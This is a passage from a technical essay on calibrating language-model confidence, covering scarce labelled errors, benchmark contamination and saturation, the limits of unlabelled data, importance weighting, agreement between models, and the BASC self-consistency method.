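A calibration set needs some difficult questions, because a method can't learn what errors look like without examples. If every label is "correct", fitting pushes all the confidences towards 1, because the log score keeps improving as they rise. A handful of errors, like the three in 300 labelled answers described earlier, isn't enough either.

Picking questions for their difficulty causes a different problem, which is underconfidence in ordinary use. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its users' questions and always states 0.9. A researcher who wants harder questions keeps only the one in five that an older model gets wrong. The newer model is right on 60% of these and 97.5% of the rest. A correction fitted to the hard questions would lower its confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, which is 30 percentage points below its accuracy on users' questions. Many test builders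 filter this way. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), for example, accepted an expert's question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly.

The calibration set should also contain at least as large a share of unseen questions as users ask. A model scores higher on questions whose answers it has memorised, so confidences fitted to those questions will be too high for new ones.

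Most important, the calibration set should resemble what users ask, so that their questions aren't unfamiliar. A random sample of users' questions would have the right shares of difficult questions and of ones the model has seen, but it might include very few that the model gets wrong. If a model is right 99% of the time, collecting 100 mistakes takes about 10,000 labels.

### The scarcity argument

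Hager and colleagues argue that suitable questions are running out:

1. Supervised confidence methods learn from a model's errors.
2. Published questions and their answers end up in training data.
3. Strong models answer most of the remaining questions correctly.
4. The available labelled questions therefore contain too few errors to learn from.

Their experiments assume a large stock of easy questions, no labelled questions that the model gets wrong, and an unknown number of hard questions once the model is in use. They present this setup as a simulation of the future, so the existence of a few hard tests today doesn't refute their argument. But their remedy of making a model uncertain on purpose is only worthwhile if the argument is roughly right.

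### How much the lack of errors matters

Hager and colleagues' three models all correctly answered over 90% of the easy questions used to fit the probes, but Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered only 24.7% of the expert-written science questions in GPQA. A probe that read Llama's activations before the model answered had an ECE of 0.728 on GPQA, hardly better than the 0.753 that would have come from always stating a confidence of 1.

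A probe on the same model's activations after the answer was more useful. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, its AUROC was 0.741 but its ECE was 0.455. It ranked the answers fairly well, but its confidence estimates were far too high. Platt scaling on a few hundred labelled hard questions could probably fix most of that, but a premise of the argument is that nobody has those questions.

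The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having few errors, though. GPQA differs from the easy questions in style and level as well as difficulty, so the probes may have failed partly because the questions were unfamiliar. If so, even many errors from a different subject might not help much, which would fit Yax and colleagues' results.

### Published questions in training data

Test questions spread quickly once published, and researchers call it contamination when they end up in a model's training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of training data. Even a test behind a login can get in indirectly, for instance when a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model that has seen the test.

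Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) sorts detection methods into four families. Generation-based methods test whether the model can reproduce a test question from part of it. Perturbation-based methods change the wording and measure any drop in performance or probability. Reference-based methods compare the probability the model gives the text with the probability another model gives it. Reference-free methods use only the model's own probabilities.

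None of these is dependable. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites systematic evaluations in which probability signals were often too weak to distinguish text a modern model had seen from text it hadn't. Searching for matching text can miss paraphrased and translated copies, according to *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026). Such copies matter because, in experiments described by the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), altered test questions raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain. The survey also notes that training on human feedback can erase the probability signals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that detectors can't certify that a test will stay out of future training data.

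Estimates of contamination vary widely, even for a single test. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a conservative rule marked 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated, while 72.5% triggered some signal of memorisation in six leading models. Changing the surface form of the questions cut accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Some of that drop could come from a general sensitivity to wording rather than from memorisation.

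The difference between 13.8% and 72.5% could decide whether a model appears safe to use. Suppose a model gets 3% of new questions wrong and never makes a mistake on a memorised one. If it has memorised 13.8% of the test, its measured error rate is 2.6%, which is above the 2% limit in the earlier cost example. If it has memorised 72.5%, the measured rate is 0.8% and the model appears to pass.

Published questions tend to end up in training data, and nobody can reliably tell which ones a given model has seen. The best protection is to test the model on questions that were written after its training data ends or that have never been published.

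### Saturated tests and the price of new ones

Questions can become easy for newer models even if they stay private. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. On about 40 problems, 97.6% means one mistake, which is too few to fit anything.

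Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, so Epoch AI compares scores on those with scores on the problems it holds back. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could access and 55% of the ones it couldn't, the opposite of what we'd expect if access had helped. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the others, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro is also an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, so this is only indirect evidence about the final score.

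New hard questions are also expensive. Hager and colleagues put the cost of GPQA at about $120,000 for 398 questions, but Belshaw, in *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*, quotes the dataset's own count of 448, which works out to about $270 a question. For confidence methods, cost per error matters more than cost per question. A model that got 95% of GPQA right would make about 22 errors, so each error would have cost about $5,400 to collect. At 99%, each would have cost about $27,000.

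The other standard example is *Humanity's Last Exam*. Gabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that it involved over 1,000 experts and $500,000 in prizes, or $200 for each of its 2,500 questions. Hager and colleagues write that scores on it rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. Other reported scores are lower. The best of the February 2026 results given earlier was 45.9%, and a later list from the testing firm Artificial Analysis puts Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%. The figure of over 60% may come from models that could use tools such as web search.

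Scores rose fast by any of these figures, but a model that scores 60% still gets 1,000 of the 2,500 questions wrong, at least according to the answer key. That should be enough errors to fit a probe. However, most of the questions are public, the builders chose them for difficulty, and few users ask anything like them.

Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models improve. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, are invalid. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers those 50 and 98% of the rest. The test records 69 mistakes, but only 19 are real. A probe fitted to these labels would mostly learn to spot questions with wrong keys. Problems written by experts also contain many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the June 2026 update addressed errors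 in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

### Questions that strong models still get wrong

Strong models fail many questions on several tests from autumn 2026, so the weakest step in the scarcity argument is its claim that they answer the remaining questions correctly. *FrontierMat* (2026) has 129 problems in materials research that none of the general-purpose models solved. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives seven coding models expert-written tasks in unfamiliar codebases, and only 26 of the 699 model-task pairings earned full credit on every run. *AutoformBench* (2026) asks for advanced mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Its 341 tasks include 59 that none of the nine models solved.

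These tests consist of research problems and long technical tasks, but models also fail on simpler questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

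*Humanity's First Exam* is good evidence that a question can be easy for people and difficult for a model. It is weaker evidence that such questions are plentiful. It kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Even after this selection, a model with 96% to 98% accuracy makes only 11 to 22 mistakes in one pass through the test. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so if the best models follow the same pattern, only about three to six of those mistakes would be useful to someone who needs text questions. Repeated tries would produce more errors, but largely on the same questions.

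So errors are scarce among short questions with one clear answer, which are the cheapest to label, but not in general. A bank or hospital can't replace these questions with problems in materials research, because its own questions would then be unfamiliar to the method. The shortage is therefore of affordable labelled errors that resemble the intended use. This narrower claim is easier to defend than the original one, and it allows for other sources of questions.

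### Where fresh questions can come from

| Source | Unseen | Difficult | Like the intended use | Cheap to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of undecided events | Yes | Yes, and likely to stay so | Only if the use is forecasting | Yes, after a wait |
| Documents dated after training | Mostly | Often not | Yes, if they come from the same field | Yes, with an official answer key |
| Private expert sets | Until they leak | At first | Rarely | No |
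| Generated problems | The details, not the type | Adjustable | Rarely | Yes, if a program can check the answer |
| Reworded items | Only the wording | Slightly more than the originals | As much as the originals | Yes |
| Logged cases from real use | Usually | As much as the use itself | Yes | Usually not |

**Forecasts.** If an event hasn't happened yet, no training data can contain the outcome. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% in September. One surprise doesn't show that the market was miscalibrated, since events with a 4% chance should happen 4% of the time. The market also lists eight score ranges, and a single outcome settles all eight, so a forecasting test can have far fewer independent labels than questions.

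A more basic limitation of using forecasts for this purpose is that much of their uncertainty comes from the world, not from gaps in the model's knowledge. Hager and colleagues found that probes trained on questions with irreducible uncertainty didn't get better at recognising missing knowledge. Those questions were ambiguous or unanswerable, not about the future, but I expect a probe fitted on election forecasts to have the same difficulty with drug interactions.

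Exams, court decisions and news reports published after a model's training cutoff can supply questions in the user's own field. Labelling takes little work when an official answer key exists, and is manageable when it doesn't. *JFinBench* uses a language model to grade some answers, and replacing that grader with a second model changed overall scores by at most 1.7 percentage points. But recent questions may be easy, as the perfect exam score shows, and a new exam can repeat old questions. Users also have to keep collecting new questions, because each new model has a later training cutoff.

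Open problems are an extreme case of difficult questions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. Models must give their proofs in Lean, so a computer can label them. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the four other models solved none. All the other attempts ran out of budget without a verified proof. Problems this hard don't help with calibration, because they leave almost no finished answers to attach a confidence to.

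**Private expert sets** offer the most control and cost the most. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Labelling the answers can be just as slow. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five systems in October, and thirty experts met for two days to grade the results. Each problem was solved by at least one system, so the next batch will have to be harder to produce as many errors.

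**Generated problems.** A program can write endless new problems and work out the answers. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) tests a small model on programming problems that an interpreter labels by running the code. The exam leaves out exact copies of the training programs, but it can include the same template with different values. The paper correctly treats items from the same template as related when calculating the margin of error. With only 25 templates, a thousand items may provide little more information about a model than 25 unrelated ones would. Few users ask questions like the ones in this exam.

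Rewording an old question takes little work because the old label still applies, provided the meaning hasn't changed. It helps when a model has memorised the exact text, but not when the model remembers the underlying fact. The 7-point drop on MMLU suggests that rewording adds only a limited number of errors.

**Logged cases from real use** are the best match for a deployer because they are the questions users ask. They are usually unseen too, unless the developer trains later models on the logs. But they are hard to label. A doctor or lawyer may have to check each answer, or the outcome may take months to appear, and most of the checking only confirms answers that were right.

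A deployer will usually have many more logged questions than it can afford to label, so it needs a random sample, or at least one where it knows each case's chance of selection. Kelly and colleagues drew part of their pilot set from failures that people had posted on social media, which was a sensible way to find out what kinds of mistakes models make. But fitting a calibration method to such cases, or only to those that users complain about, would make the model's confidence far too low, because people report surprising failures and not the thousands of ordinary correct answers.

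## Why unlabelled data alone cannot show how often a model is right

Someone who can't afford labels usually has many questions and the model's answers to them. No amount of this data can show how often the model is right without some assumption about how its answers relate to the correct ones.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a model learns medicine from textbooks and then answers 1,000 questions. In world A the textbooks are reliable, and 95% of the model's answers are right. In world B the textbooks contain the same sentences, but more of them are false, and 60% of the model's answers are right.

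1. The training text is the same in both worlds, so the model gives the same answers, with the same token probabilities and the same activations.
2. A method without labels has nothing else to work with, so it gives the same confidences in both worlds.
3. Calibration requires the average confidence to equal the accuracy, which is 0.95 in world A and 0.60 in world B.
4. No number equals both, so the method is miscalibrated in at least one of the worlds.

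The best compromise is an average confidence of 0.775, which is off by 17.5 percentage points in each world. A method that must never be overconfident has to average 0.60 or less, so in world A it will be underconfident by at least 35 points. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for sets of possible answers like those from conformal prediction. A label-free rule that has to be reliable in two such worlds will produce larger sets than necessary in one of them.

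A million more unlabelled questions wouldn't help, because they would look the same in both worlds. Labelling 20 randomly chosen answers would nearly always be enough to tell the worlds apart. Concluding that we are in world A if at least 17 of the 20 answers are right, and in the other world otherwise, would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either world.

Labels for old questions cannot by themselves show how often a model is right on new ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, consider a researcher with unlimited labelled data from an old population and unlimited unlabelled data from a new one. They prove that the researcher can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new population only if some assumption determines how likely each label is for each new input. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives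 an example in which two rules fit the old labels equally well and differ only in how they label the new data.

World B seems far-fetched because we assume medical textbooks are mostly right. The evidence for that assumption comes from people who checked medical claims against outcomes, which is a form of labelling. The worlds could also differ much less and still lead to different decisions. Under the 2% error limit from the earlier cost example, we would use a model with a 1% error rate but not one with a 4% error rate, a difference of three false answers in every hundred.

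The argument rules out a guarantee of calibration that needs neither labels nor assumptions. It doesn't rule out a guarantee under a stated assumption, or a method that usually works because it suits most real cases. On their own, unlabelled data can't show that models are reliable, but they can sometimes show that models are unreliable. If two models disagree on 26% of a set of yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates must add up to at least 26%.

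### When only the mix of questions changes

One common assumption is covariate shift, where the mix of questions changes but the chance of a correct answer to any given question stays the same. Old labels then remain useful if they are weighted in proportion to how common each kind of question has become.

Write p(x) for the frequency of question x in the old labelled data and q(x) for its frequency in the new data. Let ℓ be any quantity to average, such as the outcome Z for accuracy or (C − Z)² for the Brier score. Summing over questions and outcomes,

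E_new[ℓ] = Σ q(x) P(Z | x) ℓ = Σ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × P(Z | x) ℓ = E_old[(q(x)/p(x)) × ℓ]

Under this assumption, P(Z | x) is the same for both populations, so the average over the new data equals an average over the old data with each question weighted by q(x)/p(x). This is importance weighting, and the weights require no new labels. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) uses it to fit temperature scaling and other corrections to the new population.

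Suppose the old data contain 800 cardiology and 200 dermatology questions, and the new data are 30% cardiology and 70% dermatology.

| Specialty | Old share | New share | Weight | Correct in old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Dermatology | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 130 of 200 (65%) |

Accuracy on the old data is 89%. The weighted estimate for the new data is (760 × 0.375 + 130 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 74%. Although this estimate uses 1,000 labels, it's only as precise as one based on about 340 labels from the new population, because 200 dermatology answers carry most of the weight.

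Real questions rarely fall into two groups, and most occur only once, so nobody can count their frequencies. Pampari and Ermon instead train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability r of being new, that input's weight is r/(1 − r). They tested this on a network trained on one set of labelled handwritten digits and 70% accurate on another. Ordinary temperature scaling left the network poorly calibrated on the new digits, but the weighted version calibrated it almost as well as using new labels did.

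Importance weighting fails for kinds of question that are missing from the old data. If 20% of the new questions are about psychiatry and the old data contain none, the weight for psychiatry is 0.2/0, which is undefined. Another 30% of the new questions are about cardiology and the other 50% are about dermatology. The model's correct answers in those two specialties cover 61% of all the new questions, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 61% to 81%, depending on how it does in psychiatry.

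Hager and colleagues expect that the labelled questions for strong models will all be easy. If a model got every labelled question right, any weighted average of its results is 100%, no matter how hard the new questions are.

Garg and colleagues tested a form of importance weighting that uses an image classifier's confidence to set the weights. On altered images of the kinds of object seen in training, the weighting method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 13 percentage points over four datasets. When the categories stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, the average error was 27 points. Their own method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of old answers above it equals the accuracy on the old data. It then uses the share of new answers above that threshold as its estimate of the new accuracy. Its average errors were lower, at 7 points for altered images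 and 12 for new kinds of object, and it was off by 0.8 points on new photographs for the standard ImageNet test. However, it has no general guarantee, and a user without labels couldn't tell which of these cases applied.

*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) corrupts labelled images to different degrees to create harder sets. It picks the set on which the model's average confidence is closest to that on the new images, then applies the temperature fitted on that set to the new images. This method did better than importance-weighting methods on several image tests, but it assumes that two sets with the same average confidence need the same correction.

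Assuming covariate shift can also be wrong when no kind of question is missing. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes while the question stays the same. In the earlier example of the two clinics, the model answered "ill" for 60% of patients at clinic A, where the labels came from, and for 36% at clinic B. If 75% of "ill" answers and 87.5% of "not ill" answers are correct at B, as they were at A, accuracy at B is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%.

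Clinic B could instead assume that only the share of sick patients, s, has changed (label shift). The model then answers "ill" for 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) of patients. Setting this equal to 0.36 gives s = 0.1, and the accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%. This is the true accuracy, but the unlabelled data fit both assumptions equally well. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method works for both kinds of shift.

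### Accuracy from the agreement of three models

If several models make mistakes independently, we can calculate how accurate each one is from how often they agree with each other. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, shows how to do this with three models and yes-or-no questions.

Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the models' accuracies. Models 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

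A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The same holds for the other two pairs, which makes three equations for three unknown accuracies. Multiplying the equations for the pairs that include model 1 and dividing by the one for the pair that doesn't gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and a₁ is 0.9. Substituting this into the other equations gives a₂ = 0.8 and a₃ = 0.7.

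The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Reversing every entry in the answer key turns one solution into the other without changing the models' answers. To choose between them, the user has to assume that the models beat chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) assumes this only of more than half of the models. Its method also covers models that make one type of error more often than the other, like the one at the clinics, but it still requires the models' errors to be independent of each other among the sick patients and among the healthy ones.

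### Models that share their mistakes

Language models train on much of the same text, so a false claim that is common in that text can mislead all of them. Suppose the three models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their errors are independent on 80% of the questions, but all three give the same answer on the other 20%. Their pairwise agreement rates then rise to 0.792, 0.728 and 0.696.

| | Estimate from agreement | Accuracy if the shared answers are right | Accuracy if they are wrong |
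|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Model 3 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The agreement rates are the same whether the shared answers are right or wrong, so this is the two-worlds problem again. The formula gives roughly the correct accuracies if the shared answers are right, but overestimates them by about 20 percentage points if the shared answers are wrong.

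Platanios and colleagues recognise that real errors are rarely independent. Without independence, three models have seven unknown error rates (one for each model, each pair and all three together) but only four agreement equations. Infinitely many solutions fit these equations, so they choose the one in which the errors are as independent as possible. In their experiments, which included a system that sorts noun phrases into categories, the resulting estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. The method wouldn't help in the example above, because independent errors fit the agreement rates perfectly, so it would return the same estimates.

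Large comparisons show that language models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

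The yes-or-no formula would overestimate the accuracy of current leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from a standard test, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If three judges had an accuracy of 0.92 and that correlation, any two would agree on about 93.5% of pairs. The formula would then give an accuracy of about 0.97, with an error rate of 3.4% instead of 8%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where average accuracy was 0.71 and the correlation was 0.60, the formula would give an accuracy of 0.91.

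Some of that correlation may come from wrong labels, which make accurate models all seem to err on the same questions. Models also tend to fail on the same hard questions, whatever text they were trained on.

Choosing more varied models helps only partly. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. But the formula requires three models with independent errors, and any three models from these two groups include at least two from the same group.

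Other tests found shared mistakes in several fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models, so 30 estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, though some of that is unavoidable because a surprising event leads all forecasters to make errors.

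Agreement between models is much better evidence in mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve each problem separately and measured how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems where a wrong answer can be almost any number and mistakes seldom coincide. The rate was 3.0% on the science questions in GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The models' most common answer was right on only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions, which is low for models of this kind, so the 14.3% may not apply elsewhere. Liu needed labels to find out that agreement was more reliable in mathematics than in science.

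### Disagreement between training runs

Training the same network twice gives two slightly different models, because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that the share of new inputs on which two such models disagree is close to each model's error rate. For image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, disagreement averaged 30.7% and the error rate averaged 33.7%. This was surprising because two models with that error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 67% of inputs.

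Jiang and colleagues explain the match between disagreement and error through calibration. Across many training runs, there will be some yes-or-no questions on which 80% of the runs answer yes. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these questions. If the runs are calibrated as a group, yes is correct for 80% of the questions. A random run then wrongly answers yes on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of them and wrongly answers no on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so its error rate is also 32%. If yes is correct for only 60% of the questions, the error rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%, but the disagreement is still 32%.

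Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that estimating error from disagreement is circular. The disagreement rate is the error rate that the group of models predicts for itself, so it's accurate only if the group is calibrated on the new data. Checking calibration requires labels, and anyone who has them could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their published paper, but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

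Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 image classifiers and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on familiar data, and was worse still on images from a different source. A warning about high error rates would therefore be least reliable when it's most needed. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) describes a badly calibrated group of models whose agreement rate happens to equal the accuracy, so calibration isn't strictly necessary for the two to match. But without labels, nobody can tell when this has happened.

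The method did poorly on text in tests by Garg and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small language model on Amazon reviews and estimated its accuracy on reviews from a different population. The estimate from disagreement between two runs was off by 17.9 percentage points, while the estimate from the model's average confidence, after temperature scaling on the old data, was off by 2.4 points. One possible reason is that both runs started from the same pretrained model and inherited the same mistakes.

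Training a large language model twice just to estimate its error rate would be far too expensive. Drawing two answers from one model instead takes much less compute, and Jiang and colleagues' theorem also applies to this method, provided the probabilities from which the model draws its answers are calibrated.

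## Agreement and self-assessment in place of labels

When a model answers many questions twice, the rate at which its two answers differ can be used to estimate its error rate, provided its sampling probabilities are calibrated. This estimate covers the whole set of questions, but a user deciding whether to act on an answer needs a confidence for that answer. Zollo and colleagues use the same pairs of answers to produce a confidence for each answer, with a method they call Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC).

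### One repeat answer per question

BASC predicts an answer's self-consistency, the chance that a second sampled answer agrees with it, and uses the prediction as the confidence. Measuring self-consistency for a single question takes many samples. If a model answers "Paris" 70% of the time, one repeat answer either matches "Paris" or doesn't, so it gives only a very rough estimate of that 70%.

Single tosses of many different coins do reveal the coins' average, though. Write S for an answer's self-consistency, let B be 1 if the repeat agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be any score computed from the first answer, such as its token probability. For each answer the expected value of B is S, so among answers with the same score

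E[B | U] = E[S | U]

If 70 of 100 answers with a score of 0.8 agree with their repeats, answers with that score have an average self-consistency of about 0.7, even though nobody knows the self-consistency of any one of them.

One repeat per question also makes efficient use of a fixed number of generated answers when estimating average self-consistency. Suppose self-consistency averages 0.7 and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 800 answers, a researcher could collect two for each of 400 questions and estimate the average with a standard error of √(0.7 × (1 − 0.7) / 400) ≈ 0.023. Twenty answers to each of 40 questions would measure self-consistency on each question much more precisely, but the standard error of the average would be about 0.049 because 40 questions are a small sample.

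### From agreements to confidence

The first of BASC's two stages gives each answer a score. In one version, BASC-TP, the score is the average token probability of the response. The other, BASC-L, trains a probe on the model's activations to predict whether a repeated response agreed with the answer, rather than whether the answer was right.

The second stage turns the score into a confidence by isotonic regression, with agreements in place of correctness labels. It uses questions that played no part in fitting the score. Suppose there are eight of them:

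| Score | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat agrees | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidence | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The repeat answer matched at 0.62 but not at 0.70 or 0.74, which is the wrong order for a rising curve, so the method pools the three and gives each the average, 1/3. It does the same with the next group that is out of order. A new answer with a score of 0.80 gets a confidence of 0.67, the value at the nearest fitted score, 0.81. The 0 and the 1 at the ends each come from a single question, but Zollo and colleagues used 200 or 400 questions in this stage, so their pools were larger.

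After fitting, the model has to generate only one answer to each new question.

### Results on 36 pairs of model and dataset

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of trivia and science questions. Three of the models couldn't follow the answer format outside mathematics, which left 36 pairs of model and question set. Each test used 400 unlabelled questions for fitting and 600 labelled ones for checking.

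| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC-TP | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC-L, one repeat per question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| BASC-L, four repeats in the first stage | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Self-consistency measured with 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| The same two stages fitted to correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

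BASC removes more than half of the calibration error of token probabilities. Part of the remaining error is due to chance, which contributes about 0.03 to 0.06 in a test this small. The version with labels has an error of 0.051, which may be almost entirely due to chance.

The Brier scores are less impressive. BASC-TP scores 0.167 and BASC-L 0.162 with one repeat, only slightly better than the 0.170 that always stating the model's overall accuracy would score on average, going by the accuracies that Zollo and colleagues report. So BASC mostly gets the general level of confidence right and adds only a little information about which answers are correct. Getting the level right is still useful, because measuring the model's accuracy requires labels.

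Predicting self-consistency from one answer loses much of its useful information. Measuring it directly gave an AUROC of 0.836 but required 100 extra answers to every question.

The method works on models that return only text. When the probe used activations from a separate open model that was given the question and answer, the ECE was again 0.083. Leaving out the second stage roughly doubled BASC-L's calibration error, so that stage matters more than the source of the activations.

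Distribution shift hurt BASC-TP, the simpler version, most. When fitted on one set of mathematics problems and tested on the other, BASC-TP had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of raw token probabilities, while BASC-L had 0.095. When the fitting and test questions came from different trivia and science sets, BASC-L had an ECE of 0.157, compared with 0.290 for token probabilities. Averaged over these shifts and a third kind, between languages, ECE was 0.175 for token probabilities, 0.134 for BASC-TP and 0.110 for BASC-L.

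### The error that the method controls

BASC comes with a guarantee, but the guarantee concerns self-consistency. With Z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Zollo and colleagues split the calibration error at each confidence C into two parts:

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

Suppose that among answers with confidence 0.80, repeats agree 82% of the time but only 70% of the answers are correct. The gap between confidence and agreement is 0.02, and the gap between agreement and accuracy is 0.12. The confidence is 0.10 too high, which is within the limit of 0.14 given by the sum of the two gaps.

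The first part shrinks as the number n of unlabelled questions grows, for any model and any score, however poor. But its proven upper bound falls slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/6) × √(ln n). Halving the bound takes more than 64 times as many questions, and Zollo and colleagues say it is not tight at the sample sizes they used. The bound also assumes that the questions used for fitting and the new questions come from the same population.

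Adding more unlabelled questions does not reduce the second part, the gap between how often a model agrees with itself and how often it is right. The two-worlds argument applies here because a model can agree with itself equally often whether its textbooks were true or false.

In these tests the gap depended on the subject. A hundred samples measure self-consistency almost exactly, so nearly all of that method's calibration error comes from the gap. The error was 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on trivia and science. BASC-L did slightly better on trivia and science, at 0.119, probably because its cruder confidences group together answers whose errors partly cancel. With correctness labels, the error was 0.064.

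### Training a model to match its own judgement

A model's assessment of its own answer is another possible substitute for labels. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) presents SECL, a three-step method that adjusts a model's stated confidence towards that assessment while the model is in use.

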